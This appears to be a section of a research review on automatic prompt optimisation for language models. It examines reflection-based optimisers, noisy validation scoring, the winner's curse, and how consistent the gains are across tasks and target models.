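One of the best prompts for Web of Lies succeeded because of an instruction that relied on a false claim. It told the target model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". Some puzzles have no definitive answer, so "unknown" is correct for them, but they are uncommon, and the target model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, only the section with this instruction made a difference.

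They traced the instruction to a single batch of three puzzles, all of which the target model had answered with "unknown". In this run, a second language model, the critic, evaluated the answers without access to the correct ones. Its feedback on one puzzle stated that three people were all telling the truth and that careful analysis would prove it, although it could not be determined whether one of them was. The optimiser model turned this false criticism into a general rule. When the feedback included the correct answers, the rules were usually milder, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". These rules were more accurate, but the target model often followed them only in part and stopped early.

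The criticism gave a false reason for the target model's errors, which counts against the idea that reflection works by finding the true cause of an error. It counts less against the idea that reflection provides a directional cue, because the model did need to answer "unknown" less often. The resulting rule would lower the score on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was often correct.

Melcer and colleagues then investigated why validation had helped on this task, again using a critic. They ran 40 searches without validation and 15 with it at each batch size from one to five new prompts. Testing a single new prompt before accepting it was not significantly better than accepting every new prompt, but choosing among five was. In this setting, validation seems to have helped mainly by giving the search more chances to find a strong prompt, as the sampling-and-selection account predicts.

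### An earlier test with invented errors

Nearly two years earlier, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, had raised the same doubt using older models. They gave several methods the same starting prompts and search procedure, with GPT-4 as the optimiser model, so the methods differed only in how they rewrote prompts. On many of the four reasoning and language tasks, APE's paraphrasing did about as well as methods that analysed errors.

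They then altered the recorded answers of the target model, Llama-2-70B-chat, and took "errors" from the altered record, so GPT-4 was explaining mistakes the target model had not made. On three tasks, the search progressed about as well as with real errors. On the fourth, an object-counting task, it did slightly worse, but the best scores were still close.

Ma and colleagues concluded that GPT-4, which wrote the criticisms, was probably guessing from its general knowledge of the task. They sorted the criticisms from the counting task by topic and found much the same topics for real and invented errors, and across target models. A common criticism was that the model might fail to count "a" or "an" as one. It made up 20 per cent of the criticisms for Llama's real errors and 12 per cent for the invented ones, and GPT-4 sometimes repeated it when the prompt already dealt with the point. From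 the second round on, more than half of all criticisms repeated one that the same prompt had already received.

When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the prompts from the first or second round of ProTeGi's procedure, the best results usually beat both paraphrases of the original prompts and ProTeGi's own best. Reflection had therefore added some useful content, but the prompts it produced often needed rewording before the benefit showed. The comparisons are rough, because they plotted the best of three runs for each method and ranked prompts by their test scores.

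### Pairing failures with successes

Defenders of reflection can reply that these experiments gave the optimiser model poor evidence, because a few failed answers show what went wrong but not what distinguishes them from correct ones. Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, therefore show the model both failed and correct answers. Their program uses a decision tree to group 2,000 training examples by features such as answer length and whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. It picks a group with many failures and gives the optimiser model some of them, along with successes from the same group. The optimiser model proposes an edit, and the program accepts it only if accuracy rises on 500 validation examples.

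Koh and colleagues at LinkedIn tested this on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini as both target and optimiser. The table shows exact-match accuracy on 500 test questions after one accepted edit. "Fixed" counts questions that the seed prompt got wrong and the new prompt got right, and "broken" counts the reverse.

| Evidence | Accuracy (%) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 51.4 | – | – |
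| Failures from one group | 54.6 | 35 | 19 |
| Random failures and successes | 59.0 | 52 | 14 |
| Failures and successes from one group | 60.4 | 54 | 9 |

Adding successes to failures from the same group raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Grouping the examples added only 1.4 points over a random mixture, which is well within sampling error. The successes seem to have shown the optimiser model what a good answer looked like. Most of the failures were near misses in the wrong form, such as a whole sentence where the scoring rule required a name or a year, while the successes were short. The accepted edit instructed the target model to return only the exact short answer found in the text.

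The feedback led to a useful rule, but one about format, as Melcer and colleagues would expect. The experiment covers only one dataset and one search per type of evidence, and each result rests on a single edit. Another search using only failures might have produced a better version of the short-answer rule. The program also tried a second edit, based on the plausible diagnosis that answers were leaving out necessary details, but rejected it because it fixed seven validation examples and broke 36.

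Two other methods compare a failed and a successful attempt at the same question. *ContraPrompt* (2026) extracts the difference between the two chains of reasoning, and *GEPA-Curator* (2026) retrieves an earlier success so that the optimiser model does not have to infer the fix.

### What the optimiser model needs to see

A wider comparison gives less support for favouring any one kind of evidence. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested nine strategies on five datasets, with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as both the task model and the optimiser. All nine used a search modelled on GEPA. In each of 20 rounds, the task model answered 20 training questions using a parent prompt. The optimiser then wrote five new prompts, normally after reading three of the answers for each. The program tested each new prompt on its own three examples and sent the best one to full validation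 if it had beaten its parent.

The strategies differed in what the optimiser model read and in how the program chose among the prompts the optimiser wrote. In two strategies, the optimiser read only the task description and the current prompt. One of these still tested the new prompts on examples, while the other sent the first new prompt straight to full validation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the most informative strategies, averaged over three evaluations of each final prompt. LiveBench-Math and OlympiadBench contain mathematics problems, GPQA contains science questions, and IFBench contains requests with precise constraints.

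| Evidence | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | HotpotQA | IFBench | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 34.0 | 62.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 | 65.3 | 45.9 |
| Failures only | 67.7 | 70.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Balanced failures and successes | 62.2 | 68.9 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 62.7 | 53.4 |
| Random answers | 47.3 | 62.9 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 64.9 | 49.6 |
| No examples, new prompts tested | 46.3 | 68.2 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 63.3 | 50.4 |
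| No examples, no such test | 40.8 | 67.8 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 61.8 | 47.3 |

Showing the optimiser model only failures led to the highest average score, 8.0 points above the seed prompt, which is evidence against the view that showing it successes always helps. But that lead came from one dataset, LiveBench-Math. On the other four, the seed prompt averaged 48.9 per cent, prompts written from failures alone averaged 50.4, and prompts written without seeing any examples averaged 51.4 when the program tested them. On those four datasets, testing prompts on examples therefore improved scores at least as much as writing them from examples.

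LiveBench-Math was unusual because some of its multiple-choice questions ask for the chosen letter five times, as in "EEEEE", but the scoring program accepted only a single "E". The prompt written from failures instructed the target model to ignore that request and put one letter in the box. The prompt written from balanced evidence also called for a single letter in the box, and quoted feedback that had marked "EEEEE" as wrong. These two prompts scored above 60 per cent. None of the other seven resolved the conflict this way, and none scored above 48 per cent.

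An optimiser model could hardly have guessed this from the task description, so feedback supplied information that blind sampling lacked. It is unclear how much of the 33.7-point gain came from this rule, because the same prompt also asked for concise reasoning and warned against running out of tokens. Much of the gain might be worthless outside the benchmark, since the target model had already been doing what the questions asked.

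Feedback did not help on GPQA, which depends on scientific knowledge. All eight strategies that changed the prompt scored below the seed, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Most of these differences are small, and the ninth strategy, which kept the seed, scored 1.1 points above it only because the evaluations varied. Zhou and Cheng also tested whether the optimiser model should write down facts and formulas from the examples. Telling it to do so raised the average by 0.9 points compared with forbidding it, with a gain of 6.2 on HotpotQA and losses on three of the five datasets. The study ran one search per strategy and dataset, with at most 150 test questions, so only its largest differences are reliable.

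### Habits and conventions, but seldom causes

Across these experiments, feedback was most useful when it revealed an unstated convention of the scoring program or a habit that the target model showed on many questions, such as answering "unknown" or writing too much. An optimiser can see such patterns in a handful of outputs, often even when the labels are wrong, because a wrong label can still draw attention to the habit. The causes of errors are harder to infer. For example, GEPA's optimiser models read many wrong sums produced by the defective seed prompt but never identified the order of its fields as the cause.

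Broad advice also suits some tasks better than others. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs. On tasks that require a sequence of operations, changes that added advice for the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains about six points larger than those from other changes. Changes that added redundant text were associated with results about six points worse. Only these two of 60 associations survived correction for multiple testing, and they may not be causal, because an optimiser usually changes several things at once.

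This kind of guidance soon stops helping. A prompt needs to state a scoring convention only once, and after that the remaining errors may have little in common. This would explain why more than half of GPT-4's criticisms were repeats from the second round on, and why Claude's accuracy on its training questions hardly changed after the first pass.

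## Whether a plateau is a local optimum or a limit of measurement

A search can level off while its optimiser model is still writing better prompts if the scores are too noisy to distinguish those prompts from the others. How often this happens depends on how much chance can affect a score.

### How far luck can raise a score

Suppose that a prompt answers 70 per cent of all the questions in a task correctly. When a program scores it on n random questions, the result has a standard error of

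√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For 20 questions, that is about 10 points. If an optimiser model writes 100 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the program scores each on a separate set of 20 questions, the highest score will be about 93 per cent on average. With 200 questions per prompt, it would still be about 78 per cent.

The best candidate's score is usually partly due to luck, so the candidate does worse when measured again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The student project *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* is an extreme case because it chose prompts using five questions. On a set of factual questions, its search raised the score from three correct answers out of five to four, but the seed prompt already answered all ten test questions correctly.

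Most optimisers score every candidate on the same validation questions, which shrinks the effect. Some questions are so easy or so hard that every prompt gets the same result, so they cannot make one prompt look better than another. Suppose all 100 prompts get the same 12 of the 20 questions right and the same four wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other four. Their true accuracy is still 70 per cent, but no score can exceed 16 out of 20, so the best prompt appears to reach 80 per cent instead of 93.

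Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express this as a formula. If two prompts differ in true accuracy by Δ, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of the questions, the measured difference between them has a variance of

(q − Δ²) / n

Only the questions on which the prompts disagree add noise. In the example, q is 0.1, so the standard error of the difference is 7 points, compared with 14 if each prompt were tested on different questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, q − Δ² was between about 0.03 and 0.2, which gives a standard error of 4 to 11 points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

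Scoring every prompt on the same questions still leaves two problems. If the questions happen to be easier than the task as a whole, every score is too high. And if the program reuses them in every round, a prompt that scored well by luck keeps its unearned advantage for the rest of the search.

### How a lucky prompt blocks better ones

Suppose the current best prompt has a true accuracy of 70 per cent but got 18 of the 20 questions right. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 80 per cent must get at least 19 right to replace it, and has only a 7 per cent chance of doing so. If the current prompt got 19 right, the new one must get all 20 right, and its chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the program instead tested both prompts on 20 new questions, the better one would score higher about 70 per cent of the time.

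The best score therefore stays at 90 per cent while the search keeps rejecting real improvements. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It should be weaker when new prompts are close rewrites of the current one, because both will get some of the same questions right by chance.

Hu and Tang studied searches in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four candidate prompts, and the researchers used 600 separate questions to estimate true accuracy. When the search selected prompts using 16 questions, the final prompt's score was 13 to 20 points above its true accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On TREC, a question-classification task, the larger set also led to better prompts, raising the true gain from 13.7 points to 24.2 with one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with a larger one. The 16-question searches on TREC had therefore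 stopped well short of what the same optimiser models could reach. On school mathematics, however, the difference between the two set sizes could be due to chance.

These results don't prove that lock-in caused the damage, because noisy scores also let harmful changes through. Most changes were harmful, and after the first round only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current prompt. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection questions in every round so that no prompt could keep a score inflated by luck, but the final gain did not rise. That test had only three runs. Requiring each improvement to be statistically significant lowered the gains on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points, apparently because the rule also excluded real improvements. Noise probably reduced the gains from these searches, but so did a shortage of good candidates.

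Noise can also hide a plateau. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts, using 16 validation questions. Its validation score rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and a task of sorting bank customers' queries, but true accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

A larger validation set didn't help GEPA find better prompts. After 2,250 rollouts on TREC, its true gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. The small set left enough rollouts to collect 91 prompts instead of nine, which seems to have made up for the rougher scores.

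### What more rollouts did for DCPS

DCPS, the generate-and-select control, can't get stuck at a local optimum, so any plateau in its test score must have another cause. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen ran DCPS with more rollouts on three tasks. The table shows its test accuracy in per cent on two of them.

| Task and target model | DCPS rollouts | DCPS before | DCPS after | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
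| HoVer, GPT-4.1-mini | 620 → 7,068 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HoVer, Qwen3-8B | 620 → 7,068 | 44.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 1,020 → 6,120 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,020 → 6,120 | 61.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 |

On HoVer, more candidates closed the gap to GEPA with both models, and the validation and test scores stayed within 3.3 points of each other. The first run had stopped too soon. On HotpotQA, the extra candidates helped with only one of the two models.

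On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts to 1,860 raised validation scores but lowered test scores, leaving gaps of 21.0 and 13.5 points between validation and test. If Chen kept the same 30 validation questions, DCPS compared 60 prompts. Among 60 prompts with the same true accuracy of 60 per cent, the best would score about 21 points above that accuracy by chance if each prompt had its own questions, and by a smaller margin if they shared questions. Luck in selecting the best prompt can therefore explain most of these gaps.

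It doesn't explain why the test scores fell. If all the scores are equally noisy, choosing the top scorer from a larger pool should on average leave true accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly. The fall may be due to chance, since Chen ran each setting only once. Or some of the extra prompts may have suited the validation questions in ways that didn't carry over to the test questions.

### A 45-point gap

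The largest gap between validation and test scores in Chen's experiments is on IFBench, the instruction-following task. With GPT-4.1-mini, the chosen prompt scored 96.7 per cent on validation and 51.5 per cent on the test. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 88.3 and 43.9 per cent. Chen attributes the gaps to the winner's curse, made worse by a small validation set with scores close to the maximum.

Selection accounts for at most 17 of the 45 points. DCPS chose among about 20 prompts using 30 questions. If 20 prompts with a true accuracy of 51.5 per cent had each been tested on a separate set of 30 questions, the best would have scored about 69 per cent by chance.

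Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a difference between the validation and test questions. As in GEPA's evaluation, the validation questions came from a training collection. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why prompt optimisation works on some tasks and fails on others, describes the test's 58 kinds of constraint as outside that collection's distribution. More validation questions from that collection would make the score more precise but wouldn't close the gap. Scoring the seed prompt on both sets would settle the matter, because the seed wasn't selected for its validation score. If it also scored about 30 points higher on validation, the difference in questions would be the cause.

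On the AIME-2025 mathematics problems, selection could explain more. With GPT-4.1-mini, DCPS scored 80.0 per cent on 15 validation problems and 48.0 per cent on the test, and luck could account for up to 24 points by the same calculation. The choice of validation problems also mattered. With Qwen3-8B, choosing prompts on the first 15 of 45 listed problems gave 73.3 per cent on validation and 46.0 per cent on the test. Choosing on 15 random problems gave 66.7 per cent on validation and 55.3 per cent on the test, and choosing on all 45 gave 55.6 and 53.3 per cent.

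### Questions newly right and newly wrong

The noise in a comparison depends on how many individual answers change. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted these changes in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, where GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. In the 17 runs that returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, so about a third of the validation gain did not carry over.

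Luck in selection is only one possible reason. GPT-5 also read the validation questions whose results had changed, so it could have written rules to fit them. Such fitting can raise accuracy a lot. In a separate trial, test accuracy was 95.3 per cent when GPT-5 could read the test questions and 73.4 per cent when it couldn't.

The table compares the seed prompt and the final prompt on the test questions in five cases. The hearsay task is to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law.

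| Task and target model | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| PUPA (privacy), GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

If a new prompt is no better than the old one, each changed answer is equally likely to improve or get worse, and the net change will typically be about the square root of the number of changes. For the 54 changes on the exam questions, that is about seven, so a net gain of eight could easily be luck. A split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 80 cases, and a split of 10 to 0 about once in 500. The gains on IFBench and PUPA are therefore convincing despite the small test sets.

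Most of these changes came from the new wording, which corrected some answers and spoiled others. Randomness in the target model's answers explains few of them, since only one result changed when Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench questions. A search like this can look stuck because its average score barely moves, although each new prompt still changes the target model's behaviour.

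A prompt can also seem to improve when it hasn't. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, validation accuracy went from 68 per cent to 44, 72 and then 80 over three rounds, but the final prompt got one fewer test question right than the seed prompt.

### When more questions weaken the signal

Scoring each prompt on more questions can reduce noise, but Gao and colleagues found that it can also make prompts harder to tell apart when different questions favour different prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 points on each question, but their average scores are equal.

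Gao and colleagues consider N prompts, each tested on K questions with M answers per question. If pₙₖ is the chance that prompt n leads to a correct answer on question k, pₙ is its average over the questions, and p̄ is the average over all the prompts, the expected variance of the measured scores is

((N − 1)/N²) Σₙ [ (1/K) Σₖ pₙₖ(1 − pₙₖ)/(KM) ] + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the randomness of the target model's answers. It shrinks as the total number of answers per prompt, KM, grows. The second term is the real difference between prompts on these questions, which a search needs to tell good prompts from bad ones. It also tends to shrink as K grows, because different prompts do better on different questions and these differences cancel out. On problems from AIME 2024, the second term shrank faster than the noise. On IFBench, where a prompt that helps with one question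 tends to help with others, the ratio of the two terms stayed about the same.

The method p1 therefore looks for a small set of questions on which prompts differ most. It tests a sample of prompts many times on every question, estimates the second term for each pair of questions, and keeps a pair with a high value. Gao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an optimiser model on that pair. Both the optimiser and the target model were Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

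| Training questions from AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no optimisation) | 47.0 |
| All 30 | 47.2 |
| A chosen set of four | 48.2 |
| Best chosen pair | 54.0 |
| Another chosen pair | 50.1 |
| One question | 47.8 |
| A different single question | 45.0 |

The training score stayed flat from the start with all 30 questions but rose by 21 points with the best pair of questions, although each prompt received almost the same number of answers (30 and 32 respectively). Only the questions and the number of answers to each had changed, so neither a lack of headroom nor a local optimum explains the plateau. The better prompt told the target model to think aloud, including doubts and dead ends, and also raised accuracy on three other competitions.

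A wider spread of scores is useful only if the chosen questions favour prompts that also work on other questions. The formula treats the K questions as the whole task, so it can't show whether those prompts do. Training on a single question raised the training score but did little or nothing for test accuracy. On IFBench, accuracy fell with the number of training questions, from 39.5 per cent with all 64 to 37.4 with 16 and 35.4 with one. Without optimisation it was 35.0 per cent.

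The benefit on mathematics was also uneven. With a smaller target model, the best pair raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by only 1.4 points. GEPA produced no gain when Gao and colleagues gave it the best pair as its feedback set or its validation set. A very small set of questions can therefore guide one kind of search past a plateau, but it can't generally replace a large validation set.

### Eight rounds of tests on users

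Zhu and colleagues faced much noisier scores when they used SAGE, their agent-based search, on Ash, a mental-health chatbot with real users. In each round, SAGE analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. The developers then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three new ones for about 48 hours. They adopted the new prompt with the largest gain in the share of users who returned the next day, if it passed automated checks for safety and flattery.

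Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gives a relative increase of 29.4 per cent in next-day return. That figure is too high, because each winner had the largest measured gain partly through luck. Zhu and colleagues corrected it by pulling each gain y towards the average gain of all 19 new prompts, which was 1.02 per cent:

adjusted gain = 1.02 + b(y − 1.02), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

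Here s is the standard error of the measured gain, and τ, estimated at 1.88 points, is the standard deviation of the prompts' true effects. A less precise measurement makes b smaller and shrinks the gain more. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91 per cent with a standard error of 5.00 points, which makes b about 0.12 and reduces the gain to 1.63 per cent.

After correction of all seven winners, the total gain is 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar gain of 11.1 per cent. Only two of the seven gains were convincing on their own, so a team that required clear proof in every round would have rejected most of the changes.

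This search measured the current prompt again in each round with newly assigned users, so lock-in couldn't stop it. No new prompt beat the current one in the third round, but later rounds produced further gains.

The total is still uncertain. Zhu and colleagues did not keep any group of users on the original prompt throughout, so they had to combine gains from separate experiments. The interval is also calculated as if the average effect and τ were known exactly, although both come from only 19 prompts. Returning the next day is also only an indirect sign that a chatbot helps someone's mental health.

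### Tests that would tell the causes apart

Several checks can show whether a particular search has run out of better prompts or has failed to recognise them.

1. **Measure the gain on unused questions.** Hu and Tang scored the seed and the current prompt on 64 questions that had played no part in selection, which took 128 rollouts. For searches with 16 selection questions, this reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A large drop from the selection score means that a lucky prompt may be blocking others.

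2. **Compare the best gain with chance.** Marchenko and Somov repeatedly resampled the test examples to estimate how much the best of N prompts would gain on its worst group of examples if none were truly better than the seed. On detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would give 2.7. On detecting contradictions, the best of 33 gained 3.8 points against a chance level of 1.4.

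3. **Look for better prompts among the rejects.** Marchenko and Somov took every candidate from 12 searches on toxic comments in six languages, picked the best on half of the test examples, and compared it with the search's final choice on the other half. It was significantly better in none of the 12. In those searches, poor selection had cost little, at most about a point.

4. **Continue with better scores and the same edits.** The program restarts from the plateau with several times as many questions, or with new ones in each round, and tests the same number of candidates as before. If true accuracy starts to rise again, measurement was the obstacle.

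5. **Test the neighbours precisely.** The optimiser model writes, say, 50 edits of the current prompt, and the program scores them all on a large set of new questions. If none is better, the prompt is probably a local optimum for that kind of edit, provided that larger edits or a fresh start then find a better one. If those fail too, there may be no headroom.

Only the fifth check can establish a local optimum directly, but it requires many rollouts. If two prompts' results differ on 10 per cent of questions, the program needs about 870 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Testing 50 edits would take about 43,500 rollouts, 11 times as many as GEPA used per task in Chen's comparison.

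## How stable the gains are across tasks, models and runs

A test on questions not used in the search can confirm that a new prompt beats the old one, but only for one task, one target model and one run of the search. Anyone choosing a method also needs to know whether the method would also work for a different task, model or run.

### Six methods on four tasks

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks. The optimisers were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style method and PROSE, the paper's own method, which can rewrite a prompt's role, task, constraints, examples and format separately. Each run tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the target. In 49 per cent of the 72 runs, the final prompt scored lower than the unoptimised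 one.

If the new prompts had no effect, chance would put about half of them below the old prompt, so this result doesn't show that optimisation did harm in half the runs. The 72 runs are also weaker evidence than 72 independent coin tosses, because every run on a task is compared with the same unoptimised prompt. If that prompt's measured score is a point too high by luck, many of the runs on that task will seem to fail.

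Results also varied by task. On HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models that rate answers, all six methods beat the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, the searches brought no reliable gain and perhaps a small loss. If every HelpSteer2 run gained, all 35 failures fell among the 54 runs on those three tasks, a failure rate of 65 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 49 per cent for the three tasks, but its abstract gives that figure for all 72 runs.

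The small training set is one possible reason. Twenty questions are too few to distinguish reliably between 100 candidates, so the search may have generated better prompts but not selected them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that having so few questions may hold back the iterative methods.

Zhang and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call "can but doesn't". In their view, optimisation helps when a task rewards a format or structure that the target model can produce but doesn't produce by default. Instructions add nothing if the model can't produce it or already does. This explanation fits the gains from feedback on scoring conventions, such as the rule for short answers that LinkedIn's researchers found on HotpotQA. But Zhang's study found clear gains on only one task, HelpSteer2, with one model. HelpSteer2 differs from the other three tasks in many ways, and a single positive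 case can't show which differences mattered.

### The headroom test

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a check to run before a full search. It takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

1. An optimiser model writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts.
2. The program scores them and the unoptimised prompt.
3. If the best candidate gains less than two points, the developer keeps the unoptimised prompt.
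4. If it gains more, the developer looks for a format or structure that the target model knows but doesn't use by default.

The check is a small generate-and-select run, so the winner's curse affects it too. If 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the unoptimised prompt, the best will on average appear better by about 1.9 times the standard error of a score. To keep that chance gain below two points, the standard error must be below about 1.1 points. This takes about 440 right-or-wrong questions if any two prompts differ in correctness on a tenth of them. With fewer questions, the check will often show headroom where there is none, so a promising candidate needs a second measurement on new questions.

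A negative result is more reliable, because luck tends to raise the best score. It can still be wrong if the optimiser model never writes the prompt that would help. For example, someone who tested twenty rewrites of GEPA's defective seed from the same optimiser model would probably have concluded that the task had no headroom.

### Prompts for two agents

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether prompts in a two-agent system need joint optimisation. The second agent works on the first one's output, so a prompt might work well only with a particular prompt for the other agent. They tried ten prompts for each agent in all 100 combinations, with 18,000 evaluations in total. They used analysis of variance to divide the variation in scores into parts due to each agent's prompt, particular pairings, and noise. The F ratio, which compares the variation due to pairings with the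 noise, was below 1 in every test. The pairings therefore mattered no more than noise would, and Zhang and colleagues recommend optimising the two prompts separately.

An overall test of this kind can miss one exceptional pair. If each of the 100 pairs were tested on 30 questions, with a noise standard deviation of 30 points per question, a single pair that scored 18 points more than expected from its two prompts would raise F by only about 0.1. The result makes widespread interactions between the two agents unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rare good combination. It also doesn't cover interactions between instructions within one prompt.

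A later version of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* keeps all these headline figures and adds a possible explanation. It argues that training a model to follow instructions makes its output much the same however a user phrases the request. That may hold for average scores, but individual answers vary more. In the nine combinations of task and target model that Mitra and Mahmud tested, replacing the seed prompt with the final one changed whether the answer was correct on 6 to 35 per cent of the test questions, although those prompts differed in more than phrasing.

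### Six datasets and one small model

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, also found no average gain from rewriting instructions. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 test questions from each of six datasets, which covered arithmetic, logical fallacies, navigation, reading, social situations and facts. Their optimiser, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini, imitates PE2. For up to three rounds, it uses wrong answers to revise prompts and chooses among the revisions on validation examples.

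The unoptimised prompts averaged 74.5 per cent. After optimisation with 100, 200 or 300 examples, the averages were 74.1, 74.3 and 74.0, so using more examples didn't help. Across the 18 combinations of dataset and sample size, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in one. No change exceeded three points, which is about the standard error of a single score on 200 questions.

The base prompts asked for an answer without an explanation, and the optimiser model had to preserve the output format, so it couldn't tell the target model to work through a problem before answering. That instruction is a common source of large gains in other studies.

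Accuracy did rise when a program added to each question the five most similar solved examples from a pool of 300. The average rose to 78.3 per cent, and accuracy on arithmetic rose from 54.5 to 66.0 per cent. A lack of gains from rewriting instructions therefore doesn't mean that the target model has reached its limit. The significance tests by Krazius and colleagues compare only the best configurations on each dataset, so they don't establish how much either approach helps.

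### Which edits go with gains

If the benefit depends on the task, the kind of edit might explain why. Gong and Wen collected 2,095 prompt revisions from MIPROv2 and 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA. The revisions came from 11 datasets and five target models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used only the MIPROv2 revisions in their main analysis and the rest as a rough check.

GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, redundant material and advice to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared how accuracy changed after revisions that raised the rating and after revisions that didn't. They gave more weight to revisions that were unexpected given the earlier prompt. For example, if long prompts usually gain advice when revised, a long prompt that gains none gets more weight. This weighting corrects for differences that they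 recorded, but not for others, such as what the optimiser had already tried.

With 60 comparisons of features and task groups, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Eleven did, but only the associations with self-monitoring and redundant material on sequential tasks remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both associations have weaknesses. The one with self-monitoring changed direction in one of three checks that each left out a dataset, although a simple count of words about reasoning supports it. For redundant material, Gong and Wen use word count as a mechanical check, but on sequential tasks longer prompts were associated with gains of 9.7 points, the opposite of the pattern in the ratings. In one place they describe the sequential group as a single dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of words, so the results may not apply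 to sequential tasks in general.

Their broader claim, that more complex prompts harm mathematical reasoning, is exploratory. Baseline accuracy on the mathematics datasets averaged 97 per cent, so an edit could add about three points at most but could remove many more. A separate analysis of 15 comparisons found a significant loss of 10.3 points when an edit inserted phrases such as "make sure to". The loss was 27.7 points before adjustment on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but only 1.9 points on the school problems of GSM8K. The same analysis linked requests to be brief with a loss of 8.3 points on logic tasks.

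Even if these associations are real, they explain little about why some searches succeed. Once Gong and Wen allowed for headroom, the task group accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in gains. A developer can't use this study to predict whether a particular search will work.

### GEPA and SkillOpt with two target models

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* gives firmer evidence about tasks because it repeats the experiment with two recent target models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, wrote the revisions but wasn't a target. The study compares GEPA with SkillOpt, which leaves the instruction unchanged and edits a separate document of advice placed before each question. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the best score so far on a selection set.

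Both methods started from a one-line instruction. The table gives the change in score from that baseline on separate test questions, 500 from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and MATH-500 scores are the share of answers that match exactly.

| Task | Target model | Baseline | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt written by hand |
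|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA remained significant after correction for eight comparisons. The results were therefore fairly consistent across these two models and depended mostly on the task and the method. In the SAGE study, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that no strategy came first on all three tasks.

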